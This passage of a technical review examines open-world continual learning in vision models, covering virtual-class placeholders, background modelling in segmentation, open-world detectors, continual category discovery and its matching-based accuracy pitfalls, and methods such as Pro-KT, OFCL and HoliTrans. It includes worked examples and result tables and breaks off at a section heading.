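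FACT also creates artificial unknown samples by blending the intermediate features of two images from different classes, much as BER blends the images themselves. It trains each blend towards a virtual prototype, and more weakly towards the nearest real class so that the real classes don't shrink too much.

Zhou and colleagues report that FACT is more accurate than earlier few-shot methods. However, by default it uses as many virtual prototypes as there are classes still to come, a number that would be unknown in deployment. Making classes compact may also discard details that later classes need, as in the experiments on neural collapse.

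Later work varies how the placeholders are made. *Partitioned Memory Storage Inspired Few-Shot Class-Incremental learning* (2025) builds virtual classes by pasting parts of one image into another, and reports that these classes increase the distance between real prototypes. *A Forward and Backward Compatible Framework for Few-shot Class-incremental Pill Recognition* (2023) found that the usual blends don't resemble real pills, so it builds virtual classes by combining typical pill shapes with uniform colours and textures.

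Image generators could produce more realistic placeholders. *Class-Incremental Learning using Diffusion Model for Distillation and Replay* (2023) used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to create pictures of old classes for replay and distillation. It proposes also generating pictures of classes that might come later, so that the network could learn them during the first task. A network learning cats and dogs could also train on generated images of cows and foxes. The generator was probably trained on photographs of these animals, so any benefit would come partly from that data, as with pretrained networks. Training on generated cows would also make real cows a poor test of how well the network detects unknown classes.

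### Unknown objects labelled as background

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, using "background" for pixels that belong to no listed object. *Modeling the Background for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation* (Cermelli, Mancini and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when each task labels only its own classes. For example, if task 2 labels only cows and horses, then cats, a class from task 1, and trucks, a class from task 3, both count as background.

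The label on the cat directly teaches the network to forget. Cermelli and colleagues change the loss so that "background" means "background or any old class". For a pixel with that label, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log\Bigl(p(\text{background}) + \sum_{c \in \text{old}} p(c)\Bigr)$$

The table gives a worked example for one cat pixel in task 2. The last two columns show the direction and relative size of the change a gradient step makes to each logit.

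| Class | Probability | Change with ordinary loss | Change with corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10 | +0.90 | +0.02 |
| Cat | 0.70 | −0.70 | +0.12 |
| Dog | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Cow | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Horse | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The ordinary loss is 2.30, and reducing it makes "cat" less likely. The corrected loss is 0.16, because the network already gives the permitted classes a total probability of 0.85. Reducing the corrected loss raises the probability of "cat" and lowers that of the two new classes, so an unlabelled old object now helps reduce forgetting.

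Future classes cause a conflict one task later, when they are labeled. In task 1, the network learned to classify cows as background, and ordinary distillation would preserve that answer even though the pixels are now labeled "cow". The corrected distillation compares the old network's background probability with the new network's total probability for background and all new classes. Suppose the old network gave a cow pixel 0.90 for background, 0.07 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog". If the new network gives 0.80 for "cow", 0.05 for "horse" and 0.05 for background, and leaves "cat" and "dog" unchanged, its total for background and the new classes is also 0.90, so distillation no longer penalizes the new label.

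Cermelli and colleagues also start each new class with the background's output weights, adjusted so that the background and the new classes share the old background probability equally. The cow pixel then starts with a probability of 0.30 for each of background, "cow" and "horse".

They added these changes one at a time to Learning without Forgetting on Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes. The score, mean intersection over union, is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes. All figures are percentages.

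| Method | 15 old classes, then 5 together: old | New | 15 old classes, then 5 one by one: old | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | 58.9 | 36.6 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| + corrected classification loss | 63.2 | 38.1 | 12.0 | 3.7 |
| + corrected distillation | 72.9 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 4.5 |
| + new starting weights | 75.5 | 49.4 | 35.1 | 13.5 |
| Joint training | 79.1 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 72.6 |

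The images and labels stayed the same, so the gains come from how the method interprets the background. They don't show that having unlabelled objects in the images is better than having none. A rough way to test that is to compare these results with those from a version whose images contain no future classes. With future classes in the background, the overall score was higher when five classes arrived together (69.0% against 64.7%) but lower when they arrived one by one (29.7% against 37.9%). The two versions also divide the images differently, so the future classes may not be the only cause of these differences.

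### Does modelling unknown objects help a detector remember?

An object detector draws boxes around objects and names each object's class. Its training images also contain unlabelled objects, which it learns to treat as background. In *Towards Open World Object Detection*, Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) proposed ORE, a detector that marks such objects as unknown and learns their classes when labels arrive. They reported that modelling unknown objects also improved ordinary incremental detection.

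ORE takes boxes that seem to contain an object but match no label, and uses them as examples of an "unknown" class. A clustering loss pulls each object's features towards the mean of its own class and pushes them away from the means of the others, including "unknown". At test time, an energy-based identifier classifies each object as known or unknown. ORE fine-tunes on at least 50 stored objects per class after each task to limit forgetting.

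The evidence for the claim comes from Pascal VOC, where the detector learned 10, 15 or 19 classes and then the rest. Joseph and colleagues compared ORE with a version that had neither the clustering loss nor the identifier. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The figures for old and new classes are averages of the published results for each class.

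| Classes learned | Version | All classes | Old classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 10 | without both parts | 59.4 | 62.8 | 56.0 |
| | ORE | 64.6 | 60.4 | 68.8 |
| 15, then 5 | without both parts | 62.7 | 63.6 | 59.9 |
| | ORE | 68.5 | 71.8 | 58.7 |
| 19, then 1 | without both parts | 64.9 | 65.7 | 49.9 |
| | ORE | 68.9 | 69.4 | 60.1 |

Overall mAP rose by 4 to 6 points in every setting, but modelling unknown objects may not have caused the gain. The comparison removes the clustering loss and the identifier together, and the clustering loss also separates known classes from one another. ORE didn't always protect old classes either. With ten classes in each task, their mAP fell by 2.4 points, and the entire improvement came from the new classes. The identifier also needed a held-out set that included unknown objects, which a real system might not have.

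Heo, Park and Park (2026), in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*, provide a cleaner test. Their detector, DEUS, gives known and unknown objects separate regions of feature space. A second part, used during replay, separates old classes from new ones. If $S_{\text{old}}$ and $S_{\text{new}}$ are energy scores over the old and new classes, its loss for an old object is

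$$\log\bigl(1 + \exp(S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

An old object that scores 6 for the old classes and 8 for the new ones has a loss of 2.13. If its score for the new classes falls to 5, the loss is 0.31. A new object with the two scores swapped has the same loss.

The table shows what each part contributed over a sequence of four tasks with 80 classes. Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and labels as unknown.

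| Separation added | Known mAP, task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Unknown recall, task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 49.7 | 44.7 | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Known from unknown | 51.9 | 49.2 | 43.5 | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Old from new | 52.6 | 50.3 | 45.9 | 40.0% | 38.9% |
| Both | 53.3 | 50.1 | 46.0 | 66.2% | 69.0% |

Separating known from unknown objects more than doubled unknown recall but slightly lowered known mAP. Heo and colleagues attribute the loss to the detector labelling more objects as unknown. When old and new classes were also separated, adding the known-unknown separation changed known mAP by +0.7, −0.2 and +0.1 points, a close to neutral effect. The baseline was already trained on likely unknown objects, so the test measures the benefit of separating them better, not of modelling them at all.

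*NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares a detector that has no output for unknown objects with one that does. Without that output, the detector gave a known label to every unknown object it located, and labelled 66% of trucks as cars. The complete new detector found 43.5% of unknown objects, while mAP on known classes fell from 63.3 to 62.4. That drop is small relative to the improvement in detecting unknown objects, but the comparison covers only the first task, so it doesn't measure forgetting.

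Other recent papers still argue that modelling unknown objects helps. According to *Knowing the Unknown* (2026), a detector that has already found an unknown object can learn its class gradually, with less disruption to older classes. The paper reports 73.8, 75.0 and 74.5 mAP on the three Pascal VOC settings, well above ORE. But the underlying detectors have changed since 2021, so modelling unknown objects may not account for all of the gain. *Looking Beyond the Known* (2025) reports that its losses for separating known and unknown objects also help the detector retain old classes. However, *REAL-OW* (2026) shows examples in which competing open-world detectors had forgotten task 1 classes by task 4, so finding unknown objects doesn't prevent forgetting by itself.

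### Conditions for help and harm

The same photograph can help or harm the learning of known classes, depending on its training target. Suppose that during task 2 the network assigns an unlabelled photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.70 for "cat", 0.10 for "dog", 0.15 for "cow" and 0.05 for "horse". If the previous network gave "cat" 0.95, distillation over the old classes raises the "cat" logit. Outlier exposure lowers it, because 0.70 is above the target of 0.25. A trainer therefore needs to filter out images of known classes before using unlabelled images as outliers, whereas distillation benefits from keeping those images.

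Images that belong to no known class help distillation more when they resemble the known classes. Lee and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes outside the training set by their distance from the training classes in a hierarchy of categories. Closer classes gave higher accuracy and less forgetting, although even the most distant ones helped. For outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues found that making outlier text more similar to the known text improved detection, because the network could no longer rely on superficial differences. But concentrating on the hardest outliers slightly weakened detection of simple ones such as noise, so a varied set is safer than one of only close matches.

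The best mixture also depends on whether the trainer cares more about remembering old classes or about overall accuracy. In the three-teacher method on CIFAR-100, forgetting was lowest when 20% of the outside images were random and the rest resembled old classes, but accuracy was highest when 80% were random. A trainer who looked only at forgetting would choose a mixture that makes the new classes harder to learn.

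Unknown samples from future classes need a training target that can change. If cows become a known class in task 2, the label "background" or "none of these" is correct for a cow in task 1 but wrong in task 2, when distillation from the old network would keep training the new network to predict the old label. The corrected distillation for segmentation allows the probability that the old network gave to background to pass to the new classes. A class-incremental classifier that learned to reject cows would need a similar rule, or its earlier training would conflict with the new labels.

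## What happens to old classes when unknown samples are turned into new ones

A system can create new classes without human labels by grouping the samples it rejects as unknown and treating each group as a class. Researchers call this continual category discovery, or continual generalized category discovery if the unlabelled data also contain known classes. If the system wrongly rejects a sample from an old class, it can end up labelling that sample as a new class. Training on such labels then contributes to the network forgetting the old class.

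### One error through a full cycle

In a hypothetical example, a network has learned to recognise cats and dogs from labelled photographs, most of which are no longer available. It then receives 1,000 unlabelled photographs: 100 of cats, 100 of dogs, 400 of cows and 400 of horses.

1. The detector rejects all the cows and horses, but also 40 cats photographed from behind.
2. The system estimates that the 840 rejected photographs contain three classes, and clusters them into 400 cows, 400 horses and 40 cats.
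3. Each cluster becomes a class with its own row in the output layer. The third is a false class, because the network already has a class for cats.
4. The network retrains on its own labels, with 60 cats labelled "cat" and 40 labelled as the false class.

The 60 correct labels can't cancel out the 40 wrong ones. If the network already gives each of the 60 cats a probability of 0.95 for "cat", each contributes only −0.05 to the derivative of the loss with respect to the "cat" logit, or −3 in total. If it gives each of the other 40 a probability of 0.5 for "cat", they contribute +20. Training therefore lowers the "cat" logit overall, including for cats that resemble the rejected ones. If 100 more cats arrive in each later round, their labels might change as follows:

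| Round | Cats labelled "cat" | Cats labelled as the false class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 |

Xiong, Lai and Wang (2026), in *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, also warn that early wrong assignments can compound over successive stages because the learner can't return to earlier data to correct them.

### How matching can hide a swap

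Studies of continual discovery usually measure accuracy as in novel class discovery, by matching clusters to true classes in the way that scores highest:

$$\text{ACC} = \max_{p}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\bigl[y_i = p(\hat y_i)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the network's output for test image $i$, $y_i$ is the true class, and $p$ assigns each output to a different class. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best $p$ without trying every possible assignment.

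This is reasonable for new classes, whose clusters have no names, but the output for an old class already has one. Suppose a network knows cats and has discovered foxes:

| Test images | Output "cat" | Output "new class" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cats | 10 | 90 |
| 100 foxes | 90 | 10 |

Accuracy is 10% if the first output keeps the name "cat", but 90% if matching renames it "fox" and the second output "cat". Roy, Liu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Class-incremental Novel Class Discovery* that a complete swap of old and new classes would score 100% under such matching. They instead keep the old names fixed and match only the new outputs, using only images of new classes.

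In the invented cycle, matching would label the false class "cat" once it held most of the cats. If test images followed the same pattern, reported accuracy on cats would be 60%, 60% and 75% over the three rounds. If only the original class counted as "cat", accuracy would fall from 60% to 40% and then 25%.

Matching old and new classes separately can be even more misleading. *Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) found that code for earlier methods did this, which lets the same cluster count as both an old class and a new one. A network that put every cat and every fox into one cluster would score 100% on both classes, but 50% if all the images were matched together. *PACO* (2026) uses this stricter joint matching as its main measure.

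However, a single matching still allows swaps. *SCIM* (2022) doesn't match an output trained with labels to another class, although it can ignore that output if an unlabelled cluster fits the output's own class better. In the cat and fox example, this rule would reduce the score from 90% to 45%, but it wouldn't detect a false class that contained most of the cats. According to *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026), the correction by Roy and colleagues doesn't cover unlabelled data that mix old and new classes.

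*No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) recommends relying mainly on accuracy over all classes, because the separate figures for old and new classes depend on how the matching algorithm pairs clusters with classes. But overall accuracy can stay the same while accuracy falls on old classes and rises on new ones.

### The founding studies

Two studies in 2022 combined class discovery with a requirement to remember old classes. Roy and colleagues first trained a network on labelled images of the old classes, then discarded those images and gave it unlabelled images of new classes only. Their method, FRoST, needs the number of new classes in advance because it creates one output for each.

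FRoST stores the mean and variance of each old class's features. During discovery, it rehearses the old classes using artificial features drawn from these distributions. It also uses distillation to keep the feature extractor close to its earlier state. A separate output layer groups the new images, and its predictions become training labels for the shared output layer. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100, with 80 old classes and 20 new ones.

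| Version | Old classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| FRoST | 62.5 | 45.8 |
| Without feature replay | 0.0 | 57.8 |
| Without feature distillation | 0.0 | 33.1 |
| Without labels from the separate output layer | 69.2 | 0.0 |

Removing either form of protection made the shared output layer assign every old image to the wrong class. Without the labels for new images, the network never recognised a new class. When FRoST discovered two groups of ten classes in succession on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the 180 labelled classes fell from 55.2% after the first group to 42.5% after the second. Accuracy on the first discovered group rose from 27.6% to 34.8%, so discovering more classes doesn't always harm those discovered earlier.

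*Novel Class Discovery without Forgetting* (2022) also found that existing discovery methods forgot old classes catastrophically. Its method generates artificial features in place of the missing labelled data, and adds a component that detects whether a test image belongs to a known class.

Later studies often still assume that the number of new classes is known. *Large-scale Pre-trained Models are Surprisingly Strong in Incremental Novel Class Discovery* (2023) and *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (2025) both make this assumption.

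### Bias towards classes learned from labels

*Happy* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a longer sequence in which old classes reappear without labels. On CIFAR-100, the network first learns 50 classes from 400 labelled images each. Each of the five later stages adds ten new classes with 400 unlabelled images each, mixed with 25 unlabelled images of every old class. The learner stores no images, but seeing old classes again makes the task easier than class-incremental learning in which they never reappear.

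Networks trained by ordinary class-incremental learning favour the newest classes, but Ma and colleagues found that theirs favoured the old ones. It had learned the old classes from correct labels and the new ones only from labels it predicted itself, so it was overconfident about the old classes. Without their correction for this bias, it assigned 63% of test images from new classes to old classes after the first discovery stage.

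The Happy method starts by clustering all the unlabelled images. It then uses the cluster centres least similar to the old output rows as the rows for the new classes. This could create the false class in the invented example, because an old class whose features have drifted from its output row may also look new.

Happy then discourages the network from putting nearly all its probability on old classes. If $\bar p_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar p_{\text{new}}$ are the average total probabilities for the two groups in a batch, part of the loss is

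$$\bar p_{\text{old}}\log \bar p_{\text{old}} + \bar p_{\text{new}}\log \bar p_{\text{new}}$$

This term is −0.20 when 95% of the probability goes to old classes, and reaches its minimum of −0.69 when the probability is split evenly between old and new classes. Combined with similar terms within the old classes and within the new ones, it reduced the share of images from new classes that were labelled as old from 63% to 10%. However, new classes make up 64% to 76% of the unlabelled images in this test. If new classes were rare, the term could push predictions for images from old classes towards new ones.

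To limit forgetting, Happy uses feature distillation and rehearses features drawn from around each old class's mean. It rehearses a class more often if the class's mean is similar to those of other classes. With the chosen settings, a class with an average similarity of 0.5 is rehearsed 7.4 times as often as one with 0.3. This weighting raised final accuracy on the hardest of the labelled classes from 65.1% to 70.2%.

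The table shows CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) averaged over the five discovery stages. The discovery measures are the new starting rows and the probability terms.

| Version | Old classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of measures | 58.7 | 2.0 |
| Protection for old classes only | 66.3 | 2.0 |
| Discovery measures only | 67.4 | 16.4 |
| Both | 71.8 | 51.4 |

Protecting old classes added 35 points to accuracy on new ones, but only when the discovery measures were also in use. Ma and colleagues suggest that the protection preserves general features that help with clustering. Better clustering also helped the old classes, because the system gave old labels to fewer new images.

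### How a new class can spread over an old one

Dai and Chauhan (2025), in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, fine-tuned the feature extractor on the labelled classes and then froze it. Any later loss on old classes therefore can't come from changes in their features. Their method, VB-CGCD, represents each class by a Gaussian distribution and assigns an image to the class with the smallest distance

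$$d_k(x) = \sum_j \frac{(x_j - \mu_{k,j})^2}{\sigma_{k,j}^2}$$

where $\mu_{k,j}$ and $\sigma_{k,j}$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ in class $k$. This is the simplified form for independent features. The full method also uses correlations between features.

The Gaussian for a new class starts with a standard variance and widens as the method fits it to the data. As it widens, the classifier assigns more images from neighbouring classes to the new class. Suppose cats have a mean of 0 on one feature and cows a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary is at 2, and 2.3% of cats are misclassified. If the fitted standard deviation for cows grows to 2, the boundary moves to 1.33 and the share of misclassified cats rises to 9.1%, although the distribution for cats hasn't changed.

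The choice of distance contributes to this effect because it omits the penalty that a full Gaussian density applies to wide classes. Including that penalty would put the boundary at 1.66 and misclassify 4.8% of cats. Dai and Chauhan instead stop fitting a new class when the overall size of its covariance matches the average for old classes. Omitting the penalty then matters much less, because it would be roughly the same for every class.

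VB-CGCD also checks for samples of old classes that it has wrongly labelled as new. After clustering, it fits a provisional Gaussian to each cluster, compares every image with both the provisional and stored Gaussians, and relabels the image to match the one that fits best. If cats are an old class and cows a new one, this should correct the labels of a few cats that were clustered with the cows. It may not correct a compact cluster of cats photographed from behind, because that cluster's own provisional Gaussian would fit them well.

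On CIFAR-100, removing early stopping increased the drop in accuracy on the labelled classes from 6.9 to 15.8 points but raised new-class accuracy from 79.1% to 81.6%. Removing relabelling increased the drop to 9.6 points. On CUB, which has only about 25 training images per bird species, removing relabelling doubled the drop from 6.7 to 13.4 points.

### Accuracy by stage

The table shows CIFAR-100 accuracy in per cent. The researchers supplied the number of new classes in the runs for the first two pairs of columns. In the last pair, VB-CGCD estimated the number from how well separated the clusters were.

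| Stage | Happy: old | New | VB-CGCD: old | New | VB-CGCD, number estimated: old | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3 | 56.1 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 58.9 |
| 2 | 78.3 | 49.3 | 87.1 | 79.6 | 82.3 | 59.7 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 49.8 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 78.9 | 57.7 |
| 4 | 63.8 | 50.3 | 82.9 | 81.7 | 76.1 | 68.6 |
| 5 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 81.8 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 56.8 |

The fall in Happy's old-class accuracy, from 85.3% to 61.0%, greatly overstates forgetting. After each stage, the newly discovered classes are counted as old, so classes that the network never learned well pull down the average. Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on the 50 labelled classes alone fell by only 11.2 points from its initial 90.4%.

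VB-CGCD's final accuracy over all classes fell from 81.2% to 73.1% when the number of classes was estimated rather than supplied. On CUB it fell from 66.4% to 54.4%, but on Tiny-ImageNet it barely changed. Supplying the number is therefore a form of human help, and how much it improves accuracy varies widely between datasets.

### Successors in 2026

*GOAL* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2026) assigns each class a fixed direction in feature space, with all directions equally far apart. The method reserves directions for future classes, so it needs the total number of classes from the start. At each stage, it clusters the images it is most confident about and aligns them with unused directions.

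Han and colleagues report 16.1 points less forgetting with GOAL than with Happy, averaged over four datasets, but the comparison uses different groups of classes. On CIFAR-100, they give a loss of 11.8 points for GOAL, measured only on the 50 labelled classes, and 29.4 for Happy, measured on those classes and 40 discovered ones. Ma and colleagues measured a loss of 11.2 points for Happy on the labelled classes alone, which is slightly smaller than GOAL's.

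Xiong and colleagues try to prevent early labelling errors. When the network is uncertain between two classes, or two versions of it predict different classes, the method trains the network to assign the image to a temporary virtual class. The loss leaves out the competing classes, so training doesn't push the image away from either. A cat photographed from behind, for example, could then avoid being assigned to the wrong class early on. Virtual classes alone raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.0% to 70.0% but didn't improve on the 63.2% baseline on Tiny-ImageNet. Adding a loss that groups neighbouring images raised the averages to 71.3% on CIFAR-100 and 64.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

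After five stages on CIFAR-100, overall accuracy was 61.5% for GOAL and 61.3% for the virtual-class method, close to Happy's 60.0% and far below VB-CGCD's 81.2%. Neither 2026 paper compares its method with VB-CGCD. All four methods use a transformer with the same type of self-supervised pretraining, so the initial network doesn't explain the difference. VB-CGCD freezes its features after the first stage, which may explain part of the difference, but it also uses a different classifier, and its results come from a single random seed.

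### Discovery errors and forgetting

Dai and Chauhan estimated what their method would achieve if a person supplied correct labels. Their control run split each dataset into two parts and trained on both with true labels. The table compares this run with VB-CGCD, which discovered the new classes in five stages. New-class accuracy for VB-CGCD is measured just after each stage and averaged over the five.

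| Dataset | Loss on labelled classes: VB-CGCD | True labels | Accuracy on new classes: VB-CGCD | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 6.9 points | 5.1 points | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.7 points | 3.5 points | 68.1% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5.7 points | 3.2 points | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| CUB | 6.7 points | 5.1 points | 56.5% | 79.7% |

Most of the old classes' loss in accuracy remained when true labels replaced discovery. The other 1.6 to 2.5 points come from discovery errors, the larger number of stages, or both. The gap between true labels and discovery was wider for new classes on three of the datasets, at about 5 points on CIFAR-100, 9 on Tiny-ImageNet and 23 on CUB. On ImageNet-100 it was 2 points, slightly less than the gap for old classes.

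Even with true labels, not all of the loss is forgetting. On ImageNet-100, Dai and Chauhan also trained one classifier on the original classes alone and another on all classes together. Accuracy on the original classes was 93.2% for the first and 89.7% for the second. This 3.5-point drop is about as large as the loss in the two-part control, so having more classes to choose from could account for nearly all of that loss.

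The published figures also allow an estimate of final accuracy on the 50 labelled and 50 discovered classes of CIFAR-100, since each group supplies half the test images:

| Method | Labelled classes | Discovered classes |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 79% | 41% |
| GOAL | 79% | 44% |
| VB-CGCD | 85% | 78% |

The methods differ much more on discovered classes than on labelled ones. Happy's accuracy on new classes averaged 51% just after discovery and about 41% at the end. If the 83.8% from the control with true labels is a fair target, Happy was about 32 points short at discovery and lost about 10 more later, through forgetting and competition from additional classes. The target comes from a different classifier, so only a run of Happy itself with true labels could confirm the size of these two shortfalls.

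A person could prevent some of these errors without labelling every image. They could look at a few photographs from each cluster, recognise the false class of cats and merge it with the real one. But individual images in the wrong cluster would keep their wrong labels, and the control with true labels doesn't show how much of the gap this check would close.

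## Methods that transfer knowledge in both directions, and how far their evidence goes

Continual discovery reuses rejected samples by turning them into classes. Since 2023, Yujie Li and colleagues have pursued the broader aim of a model that transfers knowledge in both directions between known and unknown samples as it learns each task. Li's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Open-world Continual Learning via Knowledge Transfer* (2026), brings together three methods from this work: Pro-KT, PEAK and HoliTrans. PEAK is probably a later name for OFCL, a 2025 method from the same group, because both learn from few labels using an "adaptive knowledge space".

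### Pro-KT: a prompt bank and a threshold for each task

*Learning to Prompt Knowledge Transfer for Open-World Continual Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Pro-KT, which freezes a pretrained transformer and trains prompts, short lists of numbers attached to the transformer's input. Each task adds its own prompts to a shared bank, and each prompt has a key. At test time, Pro-KT selects the prompts whose keys best match an image's features, whichever task the prompts came from. It can therefore use prompts trained on cats to process a photograph of a cow.

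To reject unknown samples, Pro-KT sets a threshold after each task $n$:

$$\mu_n = r\,\frac{1}{|X_n|}\sum_{x \in X_n} s(x)$$

Here $X_n$ is the set of the task's training images, $s(x)$ is the network's highest output for image $x$, and $r$ is a constant. If $r$ is 0.8 and the average $s(x)$ is 10 for cats and dogs and 15 for cows and horses, the thresholds are 8 and 12. A cat image that later scores 9 passes its own task's threshold but fails the newest task's threshold of 12, which Pro-KT applies to every image when the task isn't given.

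In the experiments, the classes of the next task served as unknowns. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, AUROC was 91.0% without the task's identity and 92.7% with it. On a sequence of five different datasets, it was 82.8% without and 88.6% with. The higher figures don't show how well a deployed system would perform, since an unknown sample doesn't belong to any learned task.

Seven other detectors scored between 49.6% and 52.6% on CIFAR-100, which is close to chance. Li and colleagues don't say which network supplied their scores, so it is hard to tell how much of Pro-KT's lead comes from its prompts. Removing the threshold lowered Pro-KT's AUROC to 50.0%, which is puzzling because a single threshold doesn't affect AUROC.

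Pro-KT reached a final accuracy of 84.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.2% for DualPrompt, an earlier prompt method, and 86.1% for joint training. Its average forgetting was 5.4 points, compared with 8.4 for DualPrompt. Accuracy fell to 40.5% without the prompt bank, but that version also fine-tuned the whole transformer, so part of the drop comes from the forgetting that fine-tuning causes. Li and colleagues report only classification results for this version and only detection results for the version without a threshold, so neither test shows an effect of classification on detection or the reverse.

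The Pro-KT paper presents its method as learning from unknown samples too, but training never uses unknown samples. The prompts and thresholds come from labelled images, and a rejected sample only receives the label "unknown". The paper leaves the use of knowledge about unknown samples in later tasks to future work.

### OFCL: storing clusters of unknown samples

*Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes up that use of unknown samples. Its method, OFCL, starts with a large first task, and each later class has only five labelled images. OFCL keeps a bank of learned tokens, much like Pro-KT's prompts, and represents each class as a sphere in feature space. It assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre if the image falls inside that class's sphere, and rejects it otherwise.

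The radius is roughly the distance from the centre to the nearest images of the task's other classes, minus a margin. If that distance is about 4 for "cat" and the margin is 0.5, the radius is about 3.5. The sphere for "cat" would be larger in a task that pairs cats with trucks than in one that pairs cats with dogs, and the larger sphere might also accept foxes. Training adjusts the radius and penalises large spheres, which should limit this problem.

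OFCL then clusters the rejected samples by density and gives each cluster a sphere and a provisional label. After rejecting foxes once, the system can therefore recognise them when they reappear. If a later task teaches foxes and the new sphere overlaps the provisional one, the method merges them. A group of rejected cats could also form a provisional class, as in the discovery methods.

On the bird dataset CUB, OFCL had an AUROC of 69.7%, compared with 61.3% for the next-best detector. On MiniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it had 76.2%, compared with 59.6%. OFCL also had higher final accuracy than the other methods, at 68.9% on CUB and 87.1% on MiniImageNet. The table shows the results, as percentages, when Li and colleagues removed parts of the method.

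| Version | CUB: AUROC | CUB: accuracy | MiniImageNet: AUROC | MiniImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.7 | 63.8 | 76.2 | 65.2 |
| No selection of tokens | 66.7 | 54.5 | 75.7 | 61.3 |
| No tokens | 67.1 | 50.3 | 70.6 | 51.4 |
| No knowledge space | – | 55.2 | – | 63.0 |

Of the results in the three papers, these come closest to testing transfer in both directions. The tokens come from labelled images, and removing them made detection of unknown samples worse. But the tokens also change the features of every image, including those from the current task, so the drop in detection performance doesn't isolate what earlier classes contributed.

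The last row is relevant to transfer in the opposite direction, because the knowledge space holds the clusters of unknown samples. But the knowledge space also holds the spheres of the known classes, and without it the system classifies with a softmax layer, which could account for all of the lower accuracy. The complete method's accuracy on MiniImageNet is also 22 points lower here than in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

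### Four scenarios and a joint objective

Li, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer*, introduced HoliTrans and defined four scenarios by what recurs:

| Scenario | Known classes return in later training tasks | Unknown samples return in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| CINO (class-incremental, non-repetitive open samples) | no | no |
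| CIRO (class-incremental, repetitive open samples) | no | yes |
| KINO (knowledge-incremental, non-repetitive open samples) | yes | no |
| KIRO (knowledge-incremental, repetitive open samples) | yes | yes |

In CIRO, a fox that appears in the test after task 1 can appear again in the test after task 2. In KINO and KIRO, cats can return in task 3, perhaps photographed at night. Only CINO and CIRO fit the usual definition of class-incremental learning, in which tasks share no classes.

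The aim in all four scenarios is to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_i(h) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i(h)$$

where $h$ is the model after $t$ tasks, $\mu_i$ is its open risk on task $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ is its classification error on that task and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Open risk is the loss from treating unknown samples as known.

Suppose a strict threshold gives an open risk of 0.10 and a classification error of 0.30, because it rejects many known samples. A lenient threshold gives 0.35 and 0.08. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are 0.20 and 0.215, so the strict threshold is slightly better. With $\lambda = 0.8$, they are 0.26 and 0.13, so the lenient one is much better.

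### How HoliTrans works

HoliTrans doesn't train a network on this sum. It builds a classifier and then looks for a threshold:

1. On the first task, it trains small modules inside a pretrained transformer, then freezes them.
2. As in RanPAC, it expands the features with a fixed random matrix and computes the output weights from the running sums $G$ and $C$.
3. It stores a prototype for each class and a single estimate $\delta$ of how far samples lie from their prototypes.
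4. It draws artificial known samples around each prototype. It also draws artificial unknown samples around points between two prototypes, $(p_k + \zeta p_l)/(1+\zeta)$. Both use Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\delta$.
5. It chooses the threshold that best separates known from unknown samples.
6. At test time, it rejects an image whose highest class score is below the threshold and otherwise returns the class with that score.

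With prototypes of (4, 0) for "cat" and (0, 4) for "cow" and $\zeta = 3$, the artificial unknowns lie around (1, 3). Ninety classes give 4,005 such pairs. The fifth step maximises

$$\sum_{x \in D'}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[x \text{ known and } s(x) \ge r\bar s] + \mathbb{1}[x \text{ unknown and } s(x) < r\bar s]\Bigr)$$

where $s(x)$ is the highest class score, $\bar s$ is its average over the training images and $D'$ is the set that the method searches on. If $\bar s$ is 10 and the best $r$ is 0.7, the threshold is 7. The published formula has both inequalities the other way round, which would reward rejecting known samples, so this version follows the written description. HoliTrans finds $r$ by ternary search, which compares two values within a range, drops the third of the range beyond the worse one and repeats. This works if the number of correct decisions has a single peak.

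### Results on two datasets

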